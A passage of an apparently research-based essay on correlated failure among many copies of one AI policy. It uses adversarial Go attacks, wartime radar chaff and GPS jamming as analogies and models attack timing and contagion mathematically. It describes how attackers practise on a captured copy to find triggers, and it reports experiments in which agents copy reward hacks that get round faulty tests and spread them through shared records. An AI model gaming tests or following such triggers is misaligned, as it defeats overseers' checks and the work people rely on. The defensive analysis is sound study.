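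| Defended program | Trick | Visits | Won by the adversary | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds, ninth adversary | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, separate adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
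| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last share is large because the transformer had little training and the figure includes the computing power used to train the original adversary. Retraining that adversary against the transformer took less computing power than training the transformer.

The defences did make attacks harder, and over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But each defence stopped the variants KataGo had trained on and left it vulnerable to others, even when a human could hardly tell them apart. Once a developer releases a fixed policy, an attacker can take as long as necessary to find a variant that the developer missed.

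### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

Later work has improved the networks but has not settled whether a determined attacker can still beat them. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They tested it against the original adversary from 24 openings that already had a ring on the board, playing each opening 30 times. The adversary won 24% of games against the mixed network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional one. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and earlier defences had also done well until new adversaries were trained against them.

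KataGo has since changed design. Its developers released their first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and began using transformers for self-play that August. In their announcements, they describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient but do not mention attacks with rings. The vision transformer's defeat in 2024 is a reason to doubt that the new design is enough by itself to stop these attacks. But KataGo's networks have now had years of training that includes rings, which that transformer lacked.

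Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost all three games to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, believes people can still beat the best programs this way. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke said on a livestream in August 2026 that the method is to play like a fool, making messy moves that the AI follows until it collapses. Ke said it could work even when the AI starts with nine extra stones. Ke's claim matches Pelrine's results, but it is a player's opinion and not a test of the 2026 networks.

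KataGo is much harder to beat in ordinary play. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it by two games to one in July 2026. Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Pelrine, by contrast, had beaten a version of KataGo after giving it a head start of nine stones.

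### What made the trick reusable

The adversary could learn from every game, but KataGo's policy was fixed and it kept no memory of earlier games. A trick that worked once would therefore usually work again, whereas a human professional who had lost a large ring of stones twice would watch for it in the third game.

The attacker also had a copy to practise on. This matters more when a developer deploys many identical copies, because practising on one is as good as practising on all of them. An attacker who wanted to defeat the ten guards could buy, steal or capture one and test thousands of disguises on it in private, and the other nine would have no sign of this. The attacker would still have to deliver the finished trick to enough of the guards.

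Such searches may also come to require less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a given agent plays badly and does not need to train an adversary to find them. The paper presents it as faster and more general than the attack on KataGo, since it does not depend on how the agent works.

Each of these conditions suggests a defence. A developer can limit who gets to run a copy, let copies remember suspicious encounters, or update the policy after an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggested updating a program while its attackers are still learning, but did not test this.

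### Why self-play missed the flaw

KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself, with both sides playing to win. In theory, this should have exposed any serious weakness, because idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have removed the flaws that are easy to find.

But when KataGo plays a copy of itself, both sides wrongly judge the ring to be safe, so neither has a reason to attack it. Neither side loses a game because of the error, so training doesn't correct it. Self-play is good at finding mistakes that the program can recognise once they happen, but it often misses those that both players make.

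Wu, KataGo's developer, gave a more specific account in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defences. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network gets little practice with them, and what it learns about other large groups does not carry over well. Rings also come in many kinds, which differ in size, the empty space inside, and the state of the groups around them. An adversary needs to find only one or two kinds that work, so training against it leaves the network untrained on the rest.

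In an earlier comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suggested that the network may estimate a group's safety with a simple rule that passes counts of empty points from stone to stone. Such a rule would be right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. When the stones form a ring, the rule might count the same points more than once. Wu was over 70% confident that convolutional networks and a lack of data explained most of the problem. The vision transformer's defeat is evidence against the role of convolutional networks, but not against the role of a lack of data.

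The gift attack fits the same pattern. The rule against repetition almost never changes the right move, and Wu found that KataGo's predictions in gift-attack positions stayed the same when he changed the rule.

Tseng and colleagues also tried starting an adversary from KataGo's own weights instead of from a weak player. It made no progress against KataGo in 50 million training steps, although their other adversaries had clearly improved by then. They could not rule out that it would have succeeded with more training. Still, the result suggests that a weak player with different habits can be a better starting point for finding a policy's flaws than a strong copy of that policy. A developer who tests a model mainly by having its copies attack each other could miss such flaws. Training against a varied population of opponents may help, but Tseng and colleagues left this for future work.

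### Would a general reasoner notice the trap?

A more general AI could ask why such a bad player keeps placing stones around one particular group, which KataGo cannot do because it only plays Go. Ke said the programs lost because they do not know what their opponent is doing, and an AI that understood deception might become suspicious long before move 189. It could also check its impression in another way, for example by counting the empty points around the ring one at a time. These are good reasons not to assume that an attack on a general reasoner would succeed 95.7% of the time.

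However, reasoning still relies on the reasoner's own judgement. KataGo's search, which is a limited way of reconsidering a move, often helped. In each of ten lost games, the team's Go expert picked the last position from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits instead of 1,600, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. The search failed when the network misjudged the positions it reached. An AI that reviews its decision using the same mistaken belief can repeat the error with more confidence.

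An attacker with a copy of an AI can also practise against its reasoning. When Wang and colleagues' adversary beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came about 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 when an earlier adversary beat a KataGo with less search. The adversary had probably learned to set traps that had to be seen further ahead. Some of the difference may come from selection, because KataGo with more search would have escaped the shallower traps. An attacker could test many stories on a copy of a guard and keep the ones that raised no suspicion. Making the guard more suspicious would help only up to a point, because the guard would also turn away genuine visitors who looked unusual.

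*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a language model trained against a second model, which learned to write prompts that would make the first comply with harmful requests. The researchers then attacked the trained model with several methods that adapt to their target. Two methods that write readable prompts succeeded 7% and 10% of the time, down from 45% and 49% against the original model. A third method, which searches for strings of characters that need not make sense to a person, succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%.

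These results are better than those of the Go defences against new adversaries, but the tests differed. The attackers used existing methods and did not spend a tenth of the model's training compute on beating it. The experiment also does not show whether the model recognised that someone was trying to deceive it or had only learned to refuse more kinds of request. Today's strongest models reason much better. A fair comparison would give an adversary a fixed copy of one of them and as much time as Wang and colleagues had.

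If a general reasoner sees through a trick, its copies probably will too when they are in the same situation. Their shared design helps the defender less when an attacker can test tricks on a private copy, because the attacker can learn that one fails and try another before any deployed copy has seen the first.

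## What it takes to get from one fooled copy to a defeated system

An attacker who has practised on a captured guard and found a disguise that opens its gate has fooled one copy. To defeat the ten guards, the attacker still has to get the disguise to enough of the other gates, where the cameras see different things, and finish before the defenders change anything. In all, six conditions have to hold:

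| Condition | What can prevent it |
|---|---|
| A trigger exists | The policy goes wrong only on inputs that nobody can produce on purpose |
| The attacker finds it | The attacker has no copy to practise on, or runs out of time or computing power |
| It reaches enough copies | Separate sites, isolated networks, the cost and risk of each delivery |
| It works on copies that see different things | The trigger depends on the light, the place or what a copy remembers |
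| Enough copies fail before anyone adapts | Someone notices the early failures and warns the others, changes the policy or switches to another method |
| Their failure decides the outcome | Enough copies survive, something else can do their job, or they recover before the attacker does lasting damage |

If each of the six conditions has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The actual chance is higher because the attacker can work on some of the conditions in private. An attacker with a 10% chance of finding a trigger each month has a 96% chance of finding one within thirty months. The attacker can also test the disguise on the captured copy in different light and weather. If only delivery, the defenders' reaction and the final outcome remain uncertain, the chance of success is 0.8³, or about 51%. Those three are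 harder to rehearse, and a failed attempt may reveal the method to the defenders.

### Broadcast and separate delivery

An attacker can broadcast a trigger to every copy at once or stage it separately in front of each copy. CrowdStrike's faulty file was an accidental broadcast. The painted van has to be staged, so the attacker needs a van, a driver and a clear road for each gate, and the police may stop any of the vans on the way.

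Having many copies makes a staged attack harder, because the effort of staging grows with the number of copies. It does little against a broadcast, which takes about the same effort whether it reaches ten copies or ten thousand. But to broadcast a trigger, the attacker needs a channel that all the copies use, such as a software update, a satellite signal or a radio network. An attacker who jams the guards' radios can't also use them to send all ten a forged order.

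Some triggers cover an area. A radio jammer affects every receiver within its range, so the number of jammers an attacker needs depends on how many areas the copies occupy. The attacker might need only one jammer for ten guards along one fence, but would need ten for ten guards in ten towns.

Isolation can stop a trigger from reaching the copies that matter most. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) describe an Iranian cyber attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The attack spread to 30,000 similar workstations but did not stop the company's business or harm its critical infrastructure, which ran on isolated networks.

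### How many guards have to fail

Suppose the attacker sends a van to all ten gates at the same moment. Each van gets in with probability 0.8, and what happens at one gate does not affect the others. The chance that all ten get in is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. But the defence needs five working guards, so the attacker has to fool only six. The chance of fooling at least six is

Σ (k = 6 to 10) C(10, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.967

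or about 97%. The same attack can therefore be very likely to defeat the system and very unlikely to fool every copy. Which figure matters depends on how many survivors the defence needs:

| Working guards the defence needs | Guards the attacker has to fool | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 99% |
| 5 | 6 | 97% |
| 4 | 7 | 88% |
| 3 | 8 | 68% |
| 2 | 9 | 38% |
| 1 | 10 | 11% |

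If the developer arranged the sites so that two guards could hold them, the attacker's chance of success would drop from 97% to 38% with no change to the policy. Adding a second fence or a slower gate might help more than another round of training.

In a larger group, the outcome depends even more sharply on this threshold. If the attacker stages the trick for 100 guards, with the same 80% chance of fooling each, the number of survivors will nearly always be between 10 and 30. The defence will therefore almost certainly hold if it can manage with 10 guards and fall if it needs more than 30. An attacker will seldom need to fool all 100, which has a chance of about 2 in 10 billion.

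Average success rates can also mislead an attacker who has only one chance. RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis from a London defence institute, reports that Ukraine's interception rate for Russia's improved Iskander missiles fell to 15% in 2024 in areas defended by US-made Patriot batteries. Even so, Russian planners probably could not use that average to calculate how many missiles a given target needed. This uncertainty matters little in Ukraine, where Russia has time to attack a target again. In a war with NATO, Russia would need to be certain of hitting key targets, and even weak defences can prevent that certainty. Similarly, a 68% chance may be enough for an attacker who can return to the ten sites next week, but not for one who has only a single night.

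The calculation so far also assumes that the vans arrive together. Suppose instead that the attacker has one van and visits the gates in turn, and that after each visit there is a probability d that the defenders notice the trick and block it everywhere. If the sixth success comes on visit n, the trick must have survived the n − 1 gaps between visits, so the chance of fooling six guards is

Σ (n = 6 to 10) C(n − 1, 5) × 0.8⁶ × 0.2ⁿ⁻⁶ × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹

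This falls from 97% to about 50% with d = 0.1 and to about 11% with d = 0.3. The attacker can avoid the risk by using more vans at once, but that makes the attack more expensive and harder to keep secret.

### When divergent observations protect the copies

The guards at the ten gates never see exactly the same thing. If t is the trigger and cᵢ is everything else that copy i observes and remembers, the trick works on copy i when π(t, cᵢ) is the wrong action. Some triggers produce the wrong action for almost any cᵢ, just as the CrowdStrike file crashed running computers whatever their owners were using them for. Other triggers work only in certain contexts. The van may pass in daylight but not under a yellow lamp, or a guard may turn it away after dealing with a stolen van that morning.

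Divergent observations protect the guards by making the trick less likely to work at each gate. They also make the results at different gates more independent, which may help or harm the defence. The table compares ten guards that all have the same view, so the trick fools either all of them or none, with ten guards whose views are independent:

| Chance that the trick works at a given gate | Same view: six or more fail | Independent views: six or more fail | Independent views: all ten fail |
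|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 17% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 60% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 97% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.99% | 60% |

Independent views more than halve the attacker's chance of fooling six guards with a weak trick, but raise it with a strong one. A trick that works 80% of the time fails against every guard one time in five if they all have the same view, but usually fools about eight of them if their views are independent. If one unfooled guard is enough to protect the system, independent views help the defence at every level in the table.

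An attacker can counter some of these differences, for example by sending all ten vans at noon or choosing the six gates with the most similar lighting. But the captured copy that the attacker practises on has only the shared policy and its own memories, not the recent memories of the other nine. The attacker can look up the weather but may not be able to find out that one guard dealt with a stolen van that morning. Differences that the attacker can't observe are therefore likely to protect the guards better than those it can plan around.

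Differences in context also help little if the trigger removes information that every copy needs. A guard whose camera has been blinded may understand that someone is attacking and still not know whether to open the gate. Two military cases involved triggers of this kind, each aimed at many identical devices.

### Foil over Hamburg

By 1943 Germany's defence against night bombers depended on radar. A controller on the ground followed a bomber by radar and directed a fighter towards it by radio, until the fighter's own radar could pick the bomber up. Other radar sets aimed searchlights and anti-aircraft guns.

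Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) had a simple countermeasure, code-named Window, made of bundles of metallised paper strips cut to a length that strongly reflected German radar signals. Operators could not easily tell a falling bundle's echo from an aircraft's. The same strips disrupted the radars that guided the fighters, the radars inside the fighters and the radars that aimed the guns. Every radar that searched for the bombers also received echoes from the strips around them, so the British did not have to find each one.

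The RAF first used the foil on the night of 24 July 1943, when it sent 791 bombers to Hamburg and lost 12, or 1.5%. *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, a chapter of an RAF history, gives the loss rate for 1942 as 4.1%. The British air staff calculated that the rate had been 6.1% on the last six heavy raids against Hamburg before the foil. At that rate, the RAF would have lost about 48 bombers that night. The searchlights swung aimlessly, and British listeners heard a German controller complain, "I cannot follow any hostiles".

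At least some of the operators knew at once that the echoes were false. According to the History Learning Site, radar on the island of Heligoland appeared to show 11,000 bombers. The crew assumed that the Allies did not have that many and reported that the extra echoes made real aircraft extremely hard to pick out. An AI with good judgement might likewise recognise such a trick but be unable to overcome it. Better reasoning should help more against false information than against missing information.

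The foil affected nearly all the relevant radar sets at once, but the defence as a whole began to recover within days. By the second raid, three nights later, controllers had mostly stopped trying to guide fighters to individual bombers. Instead, they broadcast the course and height of the whole bomber stream, and pilots searched for the bombers by eye. In another new method, called Wild Boar, fighters attacked over the raid's target, where fires and searchlights lit up the bombers.

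*Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of an official Government of Canada history, quotes a German radar operator whose crew tried this over Berlin. The crew had been reluctant to give up its usual method, but it saw about twenty bombers in a short time, and the operator recalled that "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night".

| Night in 1943 | Target | Bombers sent | Lost |
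|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Hamburg | 791 | 1.5% |
| 27 July | Hamburg | 787 | 2.2% |
| 29 July | Hamburg | 777 | 3.5% |
| 2 August | Hamburg | 740 | 4.1% |
| 31 August | Berlin | 622 | 7.6% |
| 3 September | Berlin | 316 | 6.3% |

Less than six weeks after first using foil, the RAF was losing a larger share of its bombers over Berlin than it had lost over Hamburg without foil. This comparison exaggerates how far the German defences had recovered, because Berlin was farther away and strongly defended. Violent thunderstorms also contributed to the losses in the Hamburg raid of 2 August. But losses had already more than doubled between the first and third raids on Hamburg, both in good weather.

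The foil kept some of its value. According to the Canadian history, bombers that strayed outside it suffered the most. In all the major raids on German targets from late July to mid-November, the RAF lost 4.1% of its bombers, compared with 4.7% in its previous campaign against the Ruhr. German engineers also modified the radar sets that aimed the guns. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) lists two changes, Würzlaus and Nuremberg, intended to reduce the foil's effect.

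A brief failure can be decisive if the attacker can do permanent damage while it lasts. The radar failure set Germany's air defence back by some weeks, since the pilots, aircraft and guns were still there and pilots could see without radar. But it was a catastrophe for Hamburg. Losses were so low that the bombers could return to the city three more times in nine days. The second raid started a firestorm, and by the end more than 6,000 acres of the city lay in ruins.

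The recovery also depended on a method that did not share the radar's weakness. If the ten guards' cameras failed, more guards with the same cameras would not help, but a human patrol or a lock that opened only with a physical key might.

### Jammed shells in Ukraine

The US-made Excalibur is an artillery shell that steers itself to a target. It estimates its position from its own movements and corrects the estimate using signals from GPS satellites. Russian jammers can drown out those signals or imitate them. They transmit upwards into a cone-shaped area, and any guided weapon that passes through it may go off course, so Russia did not have to deceive each shell separately.

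Ukraine's military studied nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August, according to New York Times figures reported by the Kyiv Post. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the Sun Journal, also describes a drop from over half to less than 10% within months. Ukraine stopped using the shells, and the United States stopped supplying them. The guided weapons had performed well at first (The Japan Times, 2024) but became less effective as Russian forces adapted.

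The size of the drop is uncertain. Ukrainian troops fired far fewer shells in the later months, and nobody observed where many of them landed. The Kyiv Post pointed out that wrong target coordinates or programming errors could also cause misses. Some guided shells from other countries also became less effective, although they did not rely on GPS, and nobody has explained why. Jamming is probably the main cause, since Ukrainian researchers and artillery commanders both blamed it, but it may not explain the whole decline.

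Both sides adapted in the contest over guided bombs. Ukraine began to use JDAMs, kits that turn ordinary bombs into satellite-guided ones, in February 2023. Within weeks the Russians found that jamming worked, and some bombs missed by up to three quarters of a mile. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discusses leaked US documents that pointed to the same problem. In May the United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance systems. Russia increased its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. But the rate was above 60% for much of the year, so jamming hurt the bombs far less than the shells.

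Other weapons held up better because different conditions for a successful attack were missing:

- Britain's Storm Shadow missile has two other navigation systems, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. It can lose GPS and still find its target.
- Nearly 90% of the small GBU-39 bombs that aircraft dropped hit their targets. The Ukrainian assessment credited their small surface, which makes them harder for Russian systems to detect and intercept.
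- Ukraine asked for M26 rockets, which have no guidance and scatter small bombs over a wide area. Jamming can't affect them, and they don't have to land precisely.
- Before firing guided rockets, Ukrainian forces sometimes used drones to attack nearby jammers, so that the false signals would not reach the rockets.

A ground-launched version of the GBU-39 bomb performed badly, although the aircraft-dropped version was among the most reliable weapons. A Pentagon official said that a weapon had failed for several reasons, including jamming, and experts believed the official meant the ground-launched version. Using the same bomb evidently did not guarantee the same result when the rest of the system had changed.

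Whether jamming defeats an attack can depend on the target. Jamming can make a guided rocket land 50 feet or more off target. That may still destroy an ammunition depot, but a Ukrainian official noted that an error of just ten metres makes a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge land in the water.

The foil worked on its first night, and the Germans began to adapt within three days. Excalibur shells became less effective over months, while JDAMs ran into trouble within weeks and had improved guidance about three months after their introduction. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told the New York Times that a new weapon in Ukraine works best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. The speed of repair depends partly on what people can change in the field. German pilots needed only new instructions to search by eye, but new instructions could not give an Excalibur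 shell already in Ukraine a second way to navigate.

### Why an attacker may save a trick

If a trick works best the first time, the attacker has a reason to save it for an occasion that matters. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) describes the general problem. Using a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or keep it for something more important.

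Axelrod and Iliev later applied this to attacks on computers. They call the probability that a trick will still work next year if the attacker uses it now its stealth, S. The probability that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it is its persistence, P. The attacker knows what is at stake this year but not what will be at stake later, and chooses a threshold T, using the trick only when the stakes are at least that high. Let q be the chance that the stakes reach T in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. The value V of the trick is then

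V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The first part covers years when the attacker uses the trick and the second covers years when the attacker waits. Solving for V gives

V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

The best threshold maximizes V. The attacker should be patient when stealth is low, persistence is high, and a few rare occasions matter much more than the rest.

A trick against identical copies may well have low stealth, because a developer who learns of it can change the policy they all share. Suppose that using it once always gives it away, so S = 0, and that w = 0.9. The table gives the best threshold for two sets of six equally likely stakes, one rising in equal steps from 1 to 6 and the other doubling from 1 to 32:

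| Persistence of the unused trick | Stakes of 1 to 6: use it at | Stakes of 1 to 32: use it at |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 or more | 32 only |
| 80% | 3 or more | 16 or more |
| 50% | 2 or more | 8 or more |
| 10% | Any stakes | Any stakes |

An attacker who expects the trick to keep working should save it for the most important occasions. If the developer changes the policy often, the trick is likely to stop working sooner, which gives the attacker a reason to use it earlier and for smaller gains. The defenders may then suffer more small attacks, but they also learn about the flaw before a major one. This depends on the changes removing old triggers, and KataGo's developers found with the ring that training against a trick can leave close variants of it working.

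Axelrod and Iliev report that over three years, researchers independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws that others had found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, so an unused trick based on one of those flaws would probably have kept working. Those figures predate AI systems that can search for flaws, so such tricks may not last as long now.

The history of the foil shows that waiting can also be a mistake. British military chiefs approved its use in April 1942 but withdrew permission because German bombers could use foil against British radar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* reports that the RAF held it back for more than a year. Germany had also developed foil, called Düppel, but had not used it, according to Northlincsweb's *The Introduction of Window*. German commanders may also have feared giving the enemy the idea.

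By October 1942, however, British intelligence was certain that the Germans understood the principle, so the secret was no longer worth much. The foil still worked nine months later because the Germans had not yet changed their radar or tactics. British military chiefs estimated in July 1943 that using it from April would have saved 286 bombers. That figure was probably too high, since it assumed that foil would make radar-guided fighters and guns completely ineffective. Still, the British lost bombers by waiting and gained little from it, because Germany had few bombers left with which to retaliate.

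The fear of retaliation would also apply to AI if both sides used the same model. An attacker who revealed a trigger would show the opponent how to attack the attacker's own copies. The attacker would therefore have a reason to hold the trigger back, or to repair their own copies first if they could do so without revealing the flaw.

Some attackers can avoid the choice by making the damage look like an ordinary fault. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz, sped up some centrifuges in short bursts and hid the change from the control panel. It went undetected for 17 months and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that this delayed the programme by about six months. In their model, a trick that is likely to keep working after it is used is worth using early and often, even when the stakes are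 modest.

A smuggler could get goods past the ten guards by sending a single van through one gate every few weeks. An attacker who needs six gates open on the same night gains much less from that approach, because each early visit might expose the trick. If the attacker practises only on the captured guard, the defenders might go months without an incident and then see the painted van for the first time at six gates at once.

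## How contact between copies spreads faults, warnings and repairs

An attacker with only one van has to visit the ten gates in turn, which gives the guards time to learn from one another. If their radios work, a guard that discovers its mistake can warn the rest. But a fooled guard might also radio a forged order to the others, who might obey it because they trust the sender.

### Two routes to joint failure

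A common cause affects each copy directly, as the CrowdStrike update affected millions of computers. In contagion, a fault starts in one copy and spreads to others through messages, shared files or anything else they exchange. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the copies would have failed without any contact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tracing some joint failures to builders who use similar models throughout a system and others to agents that reinforce each other's errors as they interact.

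Copies that never exchange messages may still pick up the same fault from their shared surroundings. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson distinguished two kinds of spread. In agent-to-agent spread, ideas or behaviour pass between agents. In environment-to-agent spread, many agents read the same thing, such as a company's code or a popular website, and something in it makes each of them misbehave. Anderson wrote the article after several incidents in which groups of AI agents had broken rules together, but could not tell how strongly the agents had influenced each other.

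In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out that when agents all end up doing the same forbidden thing, it is hard to tell whether they told each other about it, received the same inputs or discovered it separately. The remedy depends on the answer, because cutting a communication channel does nothing about a web page that every copy reads. Anderson recommends that any AI monitoring the agents be a different model, since the same page could mislead a monitor that shared their design.

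### Working radios and jammed ones

Suppose the van fools every guard it reaches. After each success, there is a 20% chance that the fooled guard realises its mistake and raises an alert that protects all the guards the attacker has not yet reached. The first guard always fails. The second fails if the first raised no alert, which has a probability of 0.8, the third fails with probability 0.8², and so on. The expected number of guards lost is

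1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ = (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / 0.2 ≈ 4.5

If the attacker has jammed the radios, no alert gets through and all ten guards fail. The attacker needs six failures to defeat the system, and the chance of getting them depends heavily on how often fooled guards notice:

| Chance that a fooled guard raises an alert | Expected number lost | Six or more lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (or jammed radios) | 10 | 100% |
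| 5% | 8.0 | 77% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3% |

Working radios also make a large force safer. If each attack has a 20% chance of triggering an alert, the expected loss is at most 1/0.2 = 5 guards, whether there are ten guards or a thousand. This limit doesn't hold if an attacker strikes every gate at once, because the alert comes too late.

The calculation assumes that each fooled guard has a separate chance of noticing, which may be too optimistic for identical copies. If the first guard fails to notice because of a blind spot in the policy, the next one will probably miss it too. In the extreme case, either every guard can recognise the trick afterwards (a 20% chance) or none can (an 80% chance). The attacker fools one guard in the first case and all ten in the second, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 guards. Differences in what the guards observe help, because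 a guard that can see the van being unloaded may notice what the others missed.

Contagion makes jamming less attractive to some attackers. Suppose each fooled guard has a 20% chance of raising an alert and a 10% chance of relaying a forged order that makes the other nine leave their posts. An attacker who can reach only one gate defeats one guard if the radios are jammed, but an average of 1.9 if they work. An attacker who can reach all ten gates defeats ten guards if the radios are jammed, but an average of about 5.5 if they work. Contact between copies hurts the defence against an attacker who can reach only a few of them, but helps against one who can reach many.

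### Cheating among copies of one model

The best evidence that today's AI agents pass misconduct to each other comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and preregistered the design and analysis of each. Each agent had to write a program and check it against a set of tests. One test was faulty, so a correct program could not pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to get round the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

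Most of the experiments used copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so these agents shared a policy. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each team shared a record of the code its members had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

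In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the check accepted code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Every copy read the sentence, so it was a common cause of the first cheats, and the shared record then spread the cheating further.

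Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a working method, and that a rejection removes only the permission.

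Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record did not show whether the check had accepted anything. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended on the task as well as on contact. Vaid's experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of cause than this comparison, because agents with and without a cheating neighbour may have differed in other ways.

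Warnings spread through the same teams. Agents that saw one cheater's unlabelled code and no warning cheated in 61 of 80 cases. One message in the team chat from an honest teammate, naming the faulty test and the rule, reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. But when the warning came after the check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated anyway. A note that an honest agent left in the record itself, rather than in the team chat, had almost no effect.

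Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Clearing a copy's memory may therefore remove much of what it picked up from others, but it will not remove a flaw in the policy or a bad sentence in the instructions that all copies receive.

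Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Copies of a model share its resistance as well as its weaknesses, so a team made up only of this model would probably have stopped the spread at the first agent. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

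### How far a fault travels

Two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, applied the mathematics of epidemics to fleets of AI agents. Let β be the average number of agents to which one compromised agent passes the fault. If β is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and in a large fleet with random links it reaches 1/(1 − β) agents on average, or five when β = 0.8. If β is above 1, the fault can take over a large fraction S of the fleet, where

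S = 1 − e^(−βS)

An outbreak would reach 58% of the fleet at β = 1.5 and 80% at β = 2. Dividing the fleet into ten groups with no links between them would cut these figures to a tenth, but only if the outbreak starts in a single group. An attacker who can start one in every group would still cause the full loss.

Replacing the copies with different models might reduce β, but Nagaraj and Lee show that agents that respond to each other can still fail together. In their model, if each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, the fleet's average harm is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). Suppose λ is 0.2 in calm conditions and 0.6 in a crisis, when agents defer more to their peers. Average harm then doubles in the crisis, even if every agent runs a different model and makes separate mistakes. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured λ in real fleets.

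*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which false claims spread through a group of different models at a rate of 1.08, just above the level at which they sustain themselves. Mixing the models was not enough to bring the rate below that level, but a system that checked claims and adjusted how far agents trusted each other lowered it to 0.81.

The epidemic formula treats each contact as a separate chance of infection, which does not always fit AI agents. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how many of ten peers had to endorse a claim before an agent was more likely than not to accept it. Agents running a small model needed about three expert peers for a plausible claim, and more than nine if the peers were unreliable. Fooled copies might therefore persuade nobody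 until there are several of them, and then persuade everyone. But in Vaid's teams, one accepted cheat was enough to make most copies of some models cheat.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They used an automated search to find persuasive messages and released them into teams of six coding agents. Harmful ideas generally spread less than harmless ones, and the stronger models tended to resist them. Messages designed to spread among agents that could all talk to each other often failed to spread when they had to pass through one agent to reach the rest. A short warning in each agent's instructions made the agents almost completely immune. The researchers concluded that the risk is real but currently limited.

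### One repair for every copy

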